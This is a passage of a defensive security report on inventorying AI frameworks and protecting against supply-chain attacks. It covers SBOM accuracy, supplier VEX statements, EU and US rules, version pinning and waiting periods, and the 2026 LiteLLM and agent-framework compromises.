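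A third generator, cdxgen, listed about 99% of the JavaScript packages. It missed some of the rest because it skipped every lockfile in a folder called `examples`. If a team later put a demonstration chatbot from such a folder into service, cdxgen's SBOM would omit it. When there was no lockfile, Syft and Trivy returned an empty SBOM, which a reader could easily mistake for that of a project with no dependencies.

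For Python projects without lockfiles, recipients cannot safely rule out a new vulnerability because the SBOM does not list the affected component. Even the best generator in the test by Bhuiyan and colleagues missed a third of the installed packages. CISA, however, writes that tools have improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", and that they should be able to rule out a vulnerability in this way.

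All these studies scanned the source code of popular public projects. Companies may be more or less careful with their versions than these projects are, and the studies did not cover container images. Still, the results give good reason to create lockfiles before generating SBOMs, and to check each SBOM against what is installed.

### Reading images and installed packages

When Python's installer adds a package, it creates a folder, such as `langchain_core-1.2.5.dist-info`, that records the package's name, version and requirements. An image scanner unpacks a container image and reads these folders, so it does not have to guess versions from a manifest. For the shop's nightly complaints job, it would report the outdated `langchain-core` 0.3.80 that a search of the source code misses.

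A scan of the image registry does not show which images are in use. A company may have thousands of old ones, so it has to match the results against its deployment system's list of running containers. Apart from computing time, this matching is the main work involved. The company should also label each SBOM as coming from source code or from a finished image, because the two kinds can differ. CISA's guidance has a "generation context" field for this, but Prado and colleagues found that only cdxgen filled it in.

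Image scans miss whatever a program downloads after it starts, which often includes the model. They also miss code that developers copied from another project without installing it as a package. Developers of inference servers, the programs that run models, have copied code from one another's projects, and package lists don't include it. Prado and colleagues found that cdxgen tries to detect copied libraries from version numbers in file names. It assigns these matches a confidence of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for a lockfile entry. CISA suggests listing copied code by hand as if it were a separate version of the original project.

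Notebook servers and older virtual machines may not use containers at all. On those, an administrator can run a command inside each Python environment, the folder that holds one project's packages:

```
pip list
pip show langchain-core
```

`pip list` prints every installed package with its version. `pip show` adds a "Required-by" line listing the packages that depend on `langchain-core`, which fills in the record's second field. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a similar command, `pip freeze`, to get the correct answers for their test.

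Each command covers only one environment, and a data scientist's server may contain dozens. A script can find them by searching the disk for `.dist-info` folders, but it needs administrator access to every machine. The result can also be misleading after an update, because Python loads a package when a program first uses it. An assistant that started last week can keep running the old code until it restarts, even though the new version is installed.

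### Processes, laptops and network traffic

To find out what is running now, a scanner has to look at live processes. Process names don't show LangChain, but the scanner can find each Python process, work out which environment it started from, and read the package folders there. The same scan can help fill in other fields of the record, such as the user account the process runs under and, with enough privileges, the names of the secrets in its environment variables.

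Some commercial products install a sensor on each machine to record what programs load. Upwind's *AI-BOM, AI-Inventory, AI-NHI* lists three things that such a sensor detects and a file scan misses: packages that a program fetches at startup, models that it downloads on first use, and frameworks that somebody patches in place. Upwind sells this kind of sensor and gives no figures for how often these things happen, but a file scan can miss all three. Comparing the running software with the original build would reveal them.

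The complaints job runs only at night, so a single check of the running processes during the day would miss it. Short-lived cloud functions are even harder to catch. Sensors solve this by watching continuously, but the company has to buy them, install them everywhere and trust them with extensive access to its systems.

Most companies already have an endpoint inventory for laptops, a list of the applications on each staff computer that device-management software compiles. It will usually show desktop programs such as Ollama, but it is much less likely to show `langchain-core`, which sits in a project folder and not among the installed applications. To find that package, the company would have to send a script to every laptop to search for `.dist-info` folders, wait for the machines that are switched off, and explain to staff why it is searching their files. The search would still miss personal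 devices. Some vendors now inventory part of this software. According to TechInformed, Google says that Wiz's AI-BOM includes AI development tools and editor extensions.

Network logs can reveal services that every other method has missed. A program that calls a hosted model has to contact its provider, so the company's logs of outbound connections will contain names such as `api.openai.com`. The requests are encrypted, but the destination is usually visible. If a server in the finance department contacts a model provider every night and isn't in the inventory, somebody should find out what the server is doing.

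The logs do not show which framework made the call, or its version. They also miss models that run on the company's own machines. Where a LiteLLM server passes on requests from many applications, the requests all appear to come from that server, and only its own logs can show which application sent each one. If the company already collects the traffic data, most of the work is in keeping the list of providers up to date and tracing each address to a service. Tracing can be slow because containers often change addresses. Invoices from model providers also help, especially if each service has its own API key.

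A company with no inventory could reasonably start with its running images and outbound traffic. The images supply exact versions, and the traffic shows where to look for services that never went through the normal build process.

### Estimating what is still missing

Comparing two of these searches also gives a rough estimate of how many services both missed. Ecologists use the same technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

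Suppose the image scan finds 60 services that use AI frameworks, the traffic logs lead to 50, and 40 appear in both lists. Together the two searches have found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 services. The traffic logs revealed 40 of the 60 services that the image scan found, or two thirds. If they reveal two thirds of all services, then the 50 they found are two thirds of the total, which must be 75. In general:

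estimated total = (found by the scan × found in the logs) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

About five services are therefore still missing. The estimate helps the company decide whether to keep searching, though it does not identify the missing services. Chance alone gives a margin of error of roughly six services either way, so the true total could easily be 80.

A larger error comes from assuming that the two searches are independent, meaning that a service the image scan misses is as likely as any other to appear in the logs. In practice, the same services tend to escape both. An experiment on a laptop at an employee's home, for example, has no container image, and its traffic does not pass through the company's network.

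Suppose a company has 100 services, 50 well managed and 50 obscure. Each search finds 90% of the well-managed services and 10% of the obscure ones, so each finds 45 + 5 = 50. On average, 81% of the well-managed services and 1% of the obscure ones appear in both lists, a total of 41. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 services. The company has found 59, so it believes it has almost finished, but 41 are still missing.

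The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of cases that are easy to find, which makes each search look more thorough than it is. Two searches that depend on the same records, such as a source-code scan and an image scan that both cover only the official build process, will produce an especially low and unreliable estimate. Searches that can fail for different reasons produce a better estimate.

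The estimate can also be too high. If a service appears as "support-assistant" in the image scan and "web-07" in the traffic log, the company may count it as two services, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. The overlap also shrinks if the two methods cover different kinds of service. Traffic logs, for example, do not reveal local models. The company should match the lists carefully before doing the calculation. After that, shared blind spots are usually the greater concern, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

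### Keeping the inventory current

CISA recommends a new SBOM for every build or release, and a corrected one whenever someone finds a mistake. The build pipeline can do this automatically. Other parts of the record can change without a new build. For example, an administrator may give the assistant another password, or a developer may switch it to a different model by editing a setting. Changes to secrets, network rules, models and tools should also trigger an update, and so should an owner leaving.

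Notebooks and laptop experiments don't trigger inventory updates, so the company has to search for them on a schedule. Upwind recommends checking for new AI workloads every week. That seems sensible for servers, but a full search of laptops may be practical only once a month.

Upgrading the scanner can change the inventory even when the company's software has not changed. Wang and colleagues compared each scanner's Python results with those of its version from a year earlier and found that the package lists agreed by only 47% on average. A company that upgrades may therefore see hundreds of packages appear or vanish. Running the old and new versions on the same services for a week would show which differences come from the scanner.

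Responsibility for the inventory works best when split between the team that runs each service and a central team. The service's team should confirm the entries that no scanner can supply reliably, such as the purpose of each tool and the destinations of model output. The central team, usually security or platform engineering, should run the scans and follow up on services without an owner. Naming a team as owner is safer than naming a person, because people change jobs. Upwind suggests listing the service accounts (logins for programs) created in the past 90 days that can read data used by AI systems, then counting how many have no human owner.

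A stale inventory usually has many records with old "last seen" dates or the names of teams that no longer exist. Recorded versions stay the same for months although the build system shows regular releases. New services appear in the traffic logs, but nobody has added a record for months. To check more directly, the central team can pick a few services at random each month, run `pip list` inside them and compare the output with the records. If a version differs, the team should find out which update step failed, then fix both that step and the entry.

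## Frameworks inside bought software

A company cannot search the code, machines or network traffic of a service that somebody else hosts. Suppose the online shop also pays for a service that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. The supplier built it with LangChain, runs it on its own servers and holds a login to the shop's mailbox. A flaw in the supplier's copy of `langchain-core` could expose the shop's emails, and the shop's own scans would not find that copy.

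Products that the shop installs on its own machines are easier to check, because the shop can scan the supplier's container image and compare the result with the supplier's component list. For a hosted service, the shop depends on what the supplier tells it, so the two should agree on what the supplier will disclose before the shop signs the contract.

### What to ask a supplier for

A buyer's basic request to a supplier is an SBOM for each release. CISA recommends that the SBOM cover transitive dependencies at every depth. A hosted service may change several times a day, and CISA accepts that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both supplier and buyer. The supplier can let customers download a current snapshot instead.

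The US Office of Management and Budget has useful wording for such a contract. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) tells federal agencies to specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment" if they require one for a cloud platform, so a list made from source code would not be enough.

An SBOM can show that a product contains a flawed package, but not whether an attacker can reach the flaw. For that, the supplier can issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. It gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. In OpenVEX, one of the formats for these statements, the main part might look like this:

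```json
{
  "vulnerability": {"name": "CVE-2025-68664"},
  "products": [{"@id": "pkg:generic/reply-drafter@8.2"}],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path"
}
```

The last line means the product contains the vulnerable code but never runs it. A supplier can get this wrong in good faith if its developers search only their own code for calls to the vulnerable function, because they will miss any calls the framework makes internally. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to answer "not affected", so a customer with sensitive data at stake should ask how they reached that answer.

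The contract should also set notice periods, such as 24 hours for warning of an attack or a malicious release, and two working days for a first VEX statement after a critical advisory. It needs to name a security contact and a deputy, because a message to the general support address may wait in a queue. A small shop can rarely negotiate such terms with a large supplier, but it can compare what suppliers already offer before choosing one.

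### The day an advisory appears

An advisory on `langchain-core` comes out on a Tuesday morning. The shop's developer searches the SBOMs she has stored and finds version 1.1.0, which is affected, in the email service's list. The list is three weeks old. She sends the CVE number to the supplier's security contact with five questions:

- Which version of `langchain-core` is running in production now?
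- Does text from emails or from the model reach the vulnerable code?
- Which of our data and credentials can that process read?
- When will the fixed version be running?
- Have you looked for signs of an attack, and how far back?

At noon the supplier confirms version 1.1.0 and gives the status as "under investigation". Anyone can email the shop, so an attacker could get text to the model without an account. The developer therefore revokes the service's mailbox login, and staff write the replies themselves for the rest of the day.

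On Wednesday the supplier changes the status to "affected". The service stored model replies using the vulnerable code, in a process that could read the mailbox login. Version 1.2.5 has been running since seven that morning, and the supplier found no sign of an attack in 90 days of logs. The developer checks that the new SBOM lists 1.2.5, issues a new mailbox login and updates the shop's inventory. If the supplier had still been investigating, she would have had to choose between replying by hand for another day and accepting a risk she could not measure.

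When a release is malicious, the question is instead whether any of the supplier's machines installed it. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, installed the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 and later reported a breach, according to Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*. Its customers had not chosen LiteLLM. An SBOM for each release can miss such an installation if the supplier's build server installs the bad version and someone removes it before the next release. Unless the supplier can rule out an installation, the shop should replace every credential it has given that supplier.

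### Scanning suppliers from outside

Some buyers pay a rating company to examine their suppliers over the internet. Black Kite, which sells such ratings, scanned 18,160 AI suppliers for a report it released on 10 November 2026. It flagged at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them. Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount had ten or fewer employees.

The headline of eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents the flags as established flaws. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, was more careful, telling Hinton that a flag is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". Black Kite works out which software version a system is using and compares it with a list of known critical flaws, but doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit them. If a supplier applies a fix without changing the version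 number, an outside scan would still flag the system.

Black Kite did test one flaw, Rapid Reset, further. It lets attackers knock a web server offline, but only if the server has the HTTP/2 protocol switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to have the flaw. Black Kite confirmed it at 963 and found HTTP/2 switched off at 1,059. It could not check the other 880 because they were behind content delivery networks, the intermediary servers that pass on a website's traffic. Of the companies it could check, 48% were therefore exposed. Dikbiyik called Rapid Reset "the stricter case" and described no similar test for other flaws, so we cannot tell how far the 34.2% would fall.

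The scan can also miss real flaws. Like the internet search by Hou and colleagues, it cannot detect a library such as `langchain-core`, so a supplier running a vulnerable copy could still get a clean result. The 34.2% is therefore weak evidence about AI frameworks. Black Kite did find 93 companies with a flaw in n8n that attackers were known to have exploited. n8n connects AI to other systems and stores the credentials for them.

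The report also counted suppliers whose employees' logins appeared in records stolen by malware. These made up 19.9% of cloud solution providers and 4.1% of developers of models and platforms. Black Kite's explanation is that stolen logins are concentrated at suppliers that work deep inside customers' systems. The share varied more with company size, from 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees to 60.0% of those with more than 1,000, which have many more computers to infect. Black Kite has not calculated a rate per employee.

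Several insurers use Black Kite's data, and some refuse companies below a certain score, so a mistaken flag can leave a supplier without cover. Customers can treat a flag as a reason to ask the supplier for a VEX statement.

### Who has to provide what

Few of the things on the shop's list are legal rights. The main rules and guidance are:

| Rule or guidance | Date | Who is bound | Content |
| - | - | - | - |
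| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies from 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of digital products on the EU market | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM | Applies from 11 December 2027 | The same manufacturers | Draw up an SBOM |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | Issued 23 January 2026 | Federal agencies | Keep an inventory; SBOM terms are optional |
| G7 elements for AI | Published 12 May 2026 | Nobody | Suggested contents of an AI-BOM |
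| CISA minimum elements | Published 29 July 2026 | Nobody | Suggested contents of any SBOM |

Under the reporting rule, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Article 14 of the Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. An advisory on a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger a report,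 so the shop would still have to ask the manufacturer about it.

The SBOM rule requires a machine-readable list covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text of Annex I on cyberresilienceact.eu. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a list that includes `langchain` but omits `langchain-core`, which contained the December 2025 flaw. Manufacturers keep the SBOM in their technical documentation for the authorities, but Annex II, as reproduced by SpringLex, lets them decide whether to give it to users. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 generally need an SBOM only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

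Many suppliers of AI services fall outside these rules. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers remote processing only where a product needs it to perform one of its functions, as when a phone app relies on its maker's server. The shop's email service is not tied to such a product, so it is probably not covered. A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers.

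Open-source software is covered only if its maker supplies it commercially. Individual contributors are exempt, and organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. It is less clear whether LangChain is covered. The framework is free, but the company behind it also sells LangSmith, and intending to make money from related services can count as commercial activity. The shop sells no software, so building an assistant for its own website does not make it a manufacturer. As a buyer, it can demand stricter terms than the law sets.

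In the United States, Vought's memorandum withdrew a 2022 policy that had asked agencies to collect suppliers' assurances about secure development. He called its procedures "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The old policy had never strictly required SBOMs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and each may decide whether to require suppliers to provide SBOMs on request. The memorandum therefore affects suppliers only through their contracts with agencies, and private buyers gain nothing from it. Sonatype, which sells SBOM tools, accepts part of Vought's criticism in *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* but warns that the change could undo whatever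 consistency the federal market had achieved.

The guidance on AI gives buyers a checklist to attach to a contract. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes frameworks among the components to list, along with a link to information on whether known vulnerabilities in the system are exploitable. The group considered but left out an element for how independently a system can act, which would help customers judge the damage from a compromise. CISA's guidance, written with 17 partner agencies, applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 list could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act.

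### How far to rely on a supplier's SBOM

The main reason to collect SBOMs is speed. A company with 50 suppliers can search their stored SBOMs in minutes, while emailing each supplier may take days to get answers. CISA writes that SBOMs significantly improve response times, though it gives no figures. Producing SBOMs also forces suppliers to find out what they run.

A supplier's SBOM may be too old or incomplete to give the right answer. A hosted service can change hours after its supplier exports the SBOM. If the supplier generated the list from Python source code without a lockfile, it may be missing a third or more of the installed packages, as Bhuiyan and colleagues found. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it proves only who made the list and that nobody has altered it since.

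A purchasing department may request an SBOM, file it and never read it, which is close to the box-ticking that Vought objected to. Figures on how often this happens are hard to find. The G7 group says that an AI-BOM is not sufficient unless it is connected to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

If the shop finds `langchain-core` 1.1.0 in a supplier's SBOM, it has good reason to write to that supplier at once. An SBOM that omits the package does not prove that the supplier is unaffected, so the shop should also contact the suppliers with access to its most sensitive data, whatever their SBOMs contain.

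The shop can test the arrangement in advance by asking a supplier for a current SBOM and a VEX statement on an old advisory. A supplier that takes three weeks to answer is unlikely to reply within two days in an emergency. In that case, the shop would gain more from restricting the supplier's access, for example by giving the email service access to only the customer-service folder instead of the whole mailbox.

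## Choosing, fixing and updating versions

With a version range such as `langchain>=1.0`, the installer normally picks the newest release in the range, so the online shop's assistant gets fixes automatically. It would also get a malicious release if a build ran before somebody removed that release.

The shop can restrict the installer's choice in five ways, two of which this report has not yet described. An internal mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses from a public registry. A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age.

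| Control | Setting in pip or uv | Attack it stops |
| - | - | - |
| Exact pin | `litellm==1.80.0` | A malicious new release of that one package |
| Lockfile | `uv lock`, or `pip-compile --generate-hashes` | A malicious new release of any package in the application |
| Hashes | `--require-hashes` in pip; uv's lockfile includes them | Altered code under an approved version number |
| Internal mirror | `--index-url` in pip, `--default-index` in uv | A public package that copies the name of a private one |
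| Waiting period | `uploaded-prior-to` in pip, `exclude-newer` in uv | A malicious release that somebody detects within the period |

### Pins, lockfiles and hashes

Pinning `langchain` to one version doesn't pin `langchain-core`, because `langchain` lists its dependencies as version ranges. A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including dependencies. The shop's developer creates one with `uv lock`, which also records a hash for every package, and saves it with the code. Later builds install the versions in the lockfile until she changes it.

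A lockfile protects a build only if the build uses it unchanged. The command `uv sync --locked` stops with an error if the lockfile no longer matches the project's requirements, whereas plain `uv sync` updates the lockfile and continues. A nightly script that runs `uv lock --upgrade` before each build removes this protection. Many pip users treat saved `pip freeze` output as a lockfile, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that it records only names and versions, not hashes.

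The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and refuses the file if the hash differs from the one in the lockfile. This catches code altered on a mirror, for example, but does not show that the original code was harmless. If the developer creates her lockfile while the newest release is malicious, the lockfile will record that release with its correct hash, and every build will install it.

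Libraries cannot protect their users by locking exact versions of their dependencies. If two libraries required different exact versions of `langchain-core`, they could not be installed in the same environment. Library authors therefore publish version ranges and leave the locking to application developers.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The March attack on LiteLLM was part of a campaign that began on 19 March, when attackers compromised the vulnerability scanner Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Trivy, which is also one of the SBOM generators that Bhuiyan and colleagues tested, ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline.

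LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a version. LiteLLM believes that a compromised copy read the pipeline's environment variables during a scan. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI and Docker, so the scanner had access to credentials that only the publishing step needed.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. In 1.82.7 the harmful code was in LiteLLM's proxy server and ran only when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs the code in `.pth` files every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment would trigger the theft, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`,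 an address LiteLLM does not own. If it found access to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it also tried to install a backdoor on each machine.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company whose research product uses LiteLLM, noticed the attack because a computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in the code editor Cursor needed LiteLLM, and the installer fetched 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency. The `.pth` file started a second Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the machine failed. This loop was a bug in the malware, and without it the engineer might not have noticed the attack. When people began discussing the problem on GitHub, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the thread with spam.

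The sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is safer for planning because PyPI runs the registry and its download count suggests a longer period. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 in its 46 minutes. If PyPI had blocked the releases by then, the other 72,000 downloads would be hard to explain. The timelines still do not fully agree, because OSV's malware record is older than the first report PyPI says it received.

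FutureSearch also looked up every package on PyPI that directly requires LiteLLM. It found 2,337, and 2,054 of them (88%) had requirements that allowed the malicious versions:

| Requirement | Example | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions |
| - | - | - | - |
| No version given | `litellm` | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | Yes |
| Upper limit that still includes 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | Yes |
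| Lower upper limit | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | No |
| Exact pin to a safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | No |

FutureSearch calls the 88% "unprotected", which is too strong. Most libraries should publish ranges, and a lockfile from before the attack protected an application however loose those ranges were. The 74 packages that capped LiteLLM at a lower version were partly lucky, since the attackers could have numbered their release 1.81.17. The 88% does show how many ways LiteLLM could get into an environment whose owner had never heard of it. The true number is higher, because FutureSearch did not follow longer dependency chains.

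PyPI gives a better indication of how people install LiteLLM. It compared the downloads with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

One build system can download the same package hundreds of times a day, so none of these numbers is a count of victims. The security company CloudSEK reached its figure of 2,500 organisations by reconstructing who was exposed, not by counting confirmed thefts.

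The compromised PyPI packages did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which LiteLLM built from a requirements file with exact pins and without those packages. Anyone who built their own image that morning with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could have received the malware.

### The odds of being hit

Forty minutes sounds too short to matter. Suppose a company has one unpinned pipeline that builds once a day at a random time. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the chance that the build falls within a 40-minute window is 40 / 1,440, or 2.8%. For 200 such pipelines that build independently, the chance that at least one is hit is:

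1 − (1 − 40/1,440)^200 ≈ 99.6%

On average, five or six of the 200 pipelines would install the malware. With only 25 pipelines, there is still a roughly even chance that at least one would. With PyPI's window of 152 minutes, the chance for a single pipeline rises to 10.6%, and a company with 200 pipelines should expect about 21 of them to install the malware.

Real builds are not independent, because many companies run them all at night or whenever staff save new code. If all 200 pipelines started at the same random moment, the chance of any hit would fall back to 2.8%, but a hit would affect all of them. The average number of hits is the same either way. A single hit can be enough if the pipelines share credentials, as LiteLLM's own pipeline steps did.

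### October and November 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and adopted Trusted Publishers. With Trusted Publishers, PyPI accepts a package only from a named build workflow, so a stolen password is no longer enough to publish a release. FutureSearch had written that this would have prevented the March attack, which is plausible. In October, however, an attacker took over the workflow itself.

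In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026) traces this attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool was added to a public repository. LiteLLM soon removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool, which ran AI agents, and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker also stole two engineers' tokens, then redirected the release pipeline to a repository of malicious code.

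A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM was temporarily publishing fixes more often, so it had relaxed the rule to let any engineer approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

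The malicious LiteLLM version 1.107.0 went to both PyPI and Docker on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the official pipeline had built and signed it, so checking the signature would not have helped.

This time the Docker image offered no shelter. The tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to infected images. A tag is a label that the publisher can move to a different image, so a server set to fetch `main-stable` could receive the malware the next time it downloaded the image. To pin an image, a company has to name its digest, the hash of its contents:

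```
ghcr.io/berriai/litellm@sha256:<digest of the approved image>
```

The malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images were available for about 50 minutes longer, because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. Customers who used only the company's enterprise registry were unaffected, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the incident.

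*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run, so a company that read about the attack the next morning was already too late to protect its keys.

On 17 November somebody published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, dates 1.26.1 to 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 to 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30. They searched for Azure credentials in particular and, like LiteLLM 1.82.8, used a `.pth` file to run whenever Python started. The file names in 1.26.2 were different, so a search for traces of 1.26.1 would have missed it.

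Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in. Version 1.26.1 had no matching release on GitHub, and it came without the source archive and updated core package that normally accompany a new version. Read infers that somebody may have built it outside Microsoft's release process and uploaded it directly, as happened to LiteLLM in March. The damage was probably smaller than in the LiteLLM attack, because Microsoft's package gets about 41,000 downloads a week and the attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that captured at most 50 deliveries, though each delivery could contain working passwords to a company's cloud account.

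### Mirrors and waiting periods

With an internal mirror, a company downloads each package from PyPI once, checks it, and lets its builds install only from its own copy. This also guards against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package on PyPI with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number. OSV's *MAL-2026-2831* (2026) records one such package, `azure-ai-agentserver-githubcopilot`. The package only reported its own installation, so it was probably a security test, but a real attacker could use the same method to steal credentials.

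The mirror has to replace PyPI in the installer's settings. pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds a second registry and takes the best match from either one, which dependency confusion attacks exploit. By default, uv stops at the first registry that has the package.

A mirror that automatically copies new releases gives no protection from a compromised package. It may keep serving the package after PyPI has deleted it, so the company needs a way to remove a version from the mirror quickly. Running a mirror also takes staff time, and the company could reasonably do without one if it has no private packages.

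A waiting period costs much less. In uv, a three-day wait takes two lines in the project's settings:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

The equivalent for pip goes in its configuration file:

```ini
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

pip 26.0 accepts only a fixed date for this setting. PyPI announced relative periods such as `P3D` for version 26.1, so a team should check which pip its build servers have before relying on the second example. PyPI recommends setting the wait for a developer's whole machine. That also covers a plugin that calls pip or uv in the background, which the lockfile of the developer's own project does not.

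Even a one-day wait would have kept out every malicious PyPI release described above. The longest-lived malicious release in PyPI's report, a version of the Telnyx package, was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A three-day wait leaves more time to discover attacks, and the delay matters little for routine updates.

Waiting relies partly on other people installing new versions first. If everyone had ignored LiteLLM 1.82.8 for three days, FutureSearch's machine would not have crashed. But security companies also scan new packages without needing a victim first. Endor Labs reports in *agent-framework compromised* that its scanner detected both November releases within three minutes of publication. The first still took up to 38 minutes to disappear from PyPI, and a waiting period protects users between detection and removal.

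An attacker could write malware that does nothing suspicious for a week. A waiting period offers much less protection against such malware, though scanners may still recognise it. The pip and uv settings also do not apply to Docker images or to tools like Trivy that a pipeline fetches by other means, so these need their own pins.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Waiting also delays fixes, and attackers now test for newly published flaws in AI frameworks within hours. The best measurements come from the security company Sysdig, which runs honeypots (decoy servers that have a known flaw and record whoever attacks them).

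| Framework | Advisory (UTC) | First attempt (UTC) | Gap |
| - | - | - | - |
| Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows | 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 20 hours |
| LMDeploy, a server that runs models | 21 April 2026, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents | 11 May 2026, 13:56 | 11 May, 17:40 | 3 hours 44 minutes |

The Langflow flaw let anyone run code on the server with a single web request. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attackers only confirmed that it worked, but about 25 hours after the advisory one of them was copying the server's environment variables, where Langflow users keep their API keys. No exploit code was public at the time, so the attackers had apparently built their own from the advisory.

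The LMDeploy flaw let outsiders make the server fetch any web address, including internal ones. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes how, in eight minutes, an attacker used it to look for cloud credentials and databases on the decoy's internal network. LMDeploy's maintainers had posted a notice in their own repository three days before GitHub's main database listed the flaw, which gave anyone watching the repository, including attackers, a head start.

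Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports only a probe of PraisonAI. A scanner requested the list of agents, which would reveal whether the server required a login, but did not run any of them. Its operator was probably listing targets for later.

Sysdig sells software that detects attacks on running systems, so it benefits from alarming figures, and it chose which cases to publish. Each gap is shorter than the one before, but three cases are too few to show that attacks are getting faster. All three products are servers that strangers can find and attack without a password, whereas an attacker cannot scan the internet for a library such as `langchain-core`. For exposed servers, the timings are direct observations and a reason not to wait long before updating. With a strict three-day wait starting at the advisory, a PraisonAI server would have stayed vulnerable for 68 hours after the first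 probe, and a Langflow server for 47 hours after the attacker began copying secrets.

Attackers may learn of a flaw from the released fix before they see the advisory. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks follow the release of a fix, because anyone can ask an AI model to compare the new code with the old and identify the flaw. So when it fixed a critical flaw in its enterprise edition on 6 October, it gave the patched versions to paying customers through a private registry and did not publish them until 27 October.

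LiteLLM calls the trial a success, but its engineers spent most of three weeks building and testing every release twice. The company also struggled to make sure that customers knew about the fix and had installed it, so the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. The flaw affected only enterprise customers, so the secrecy didn't put other users at risk. If LiteLLM did the same for a flaw in the free version, users outside the enterprise programme would be vulnerable without knowing it. The company says it is still considering how to include them.

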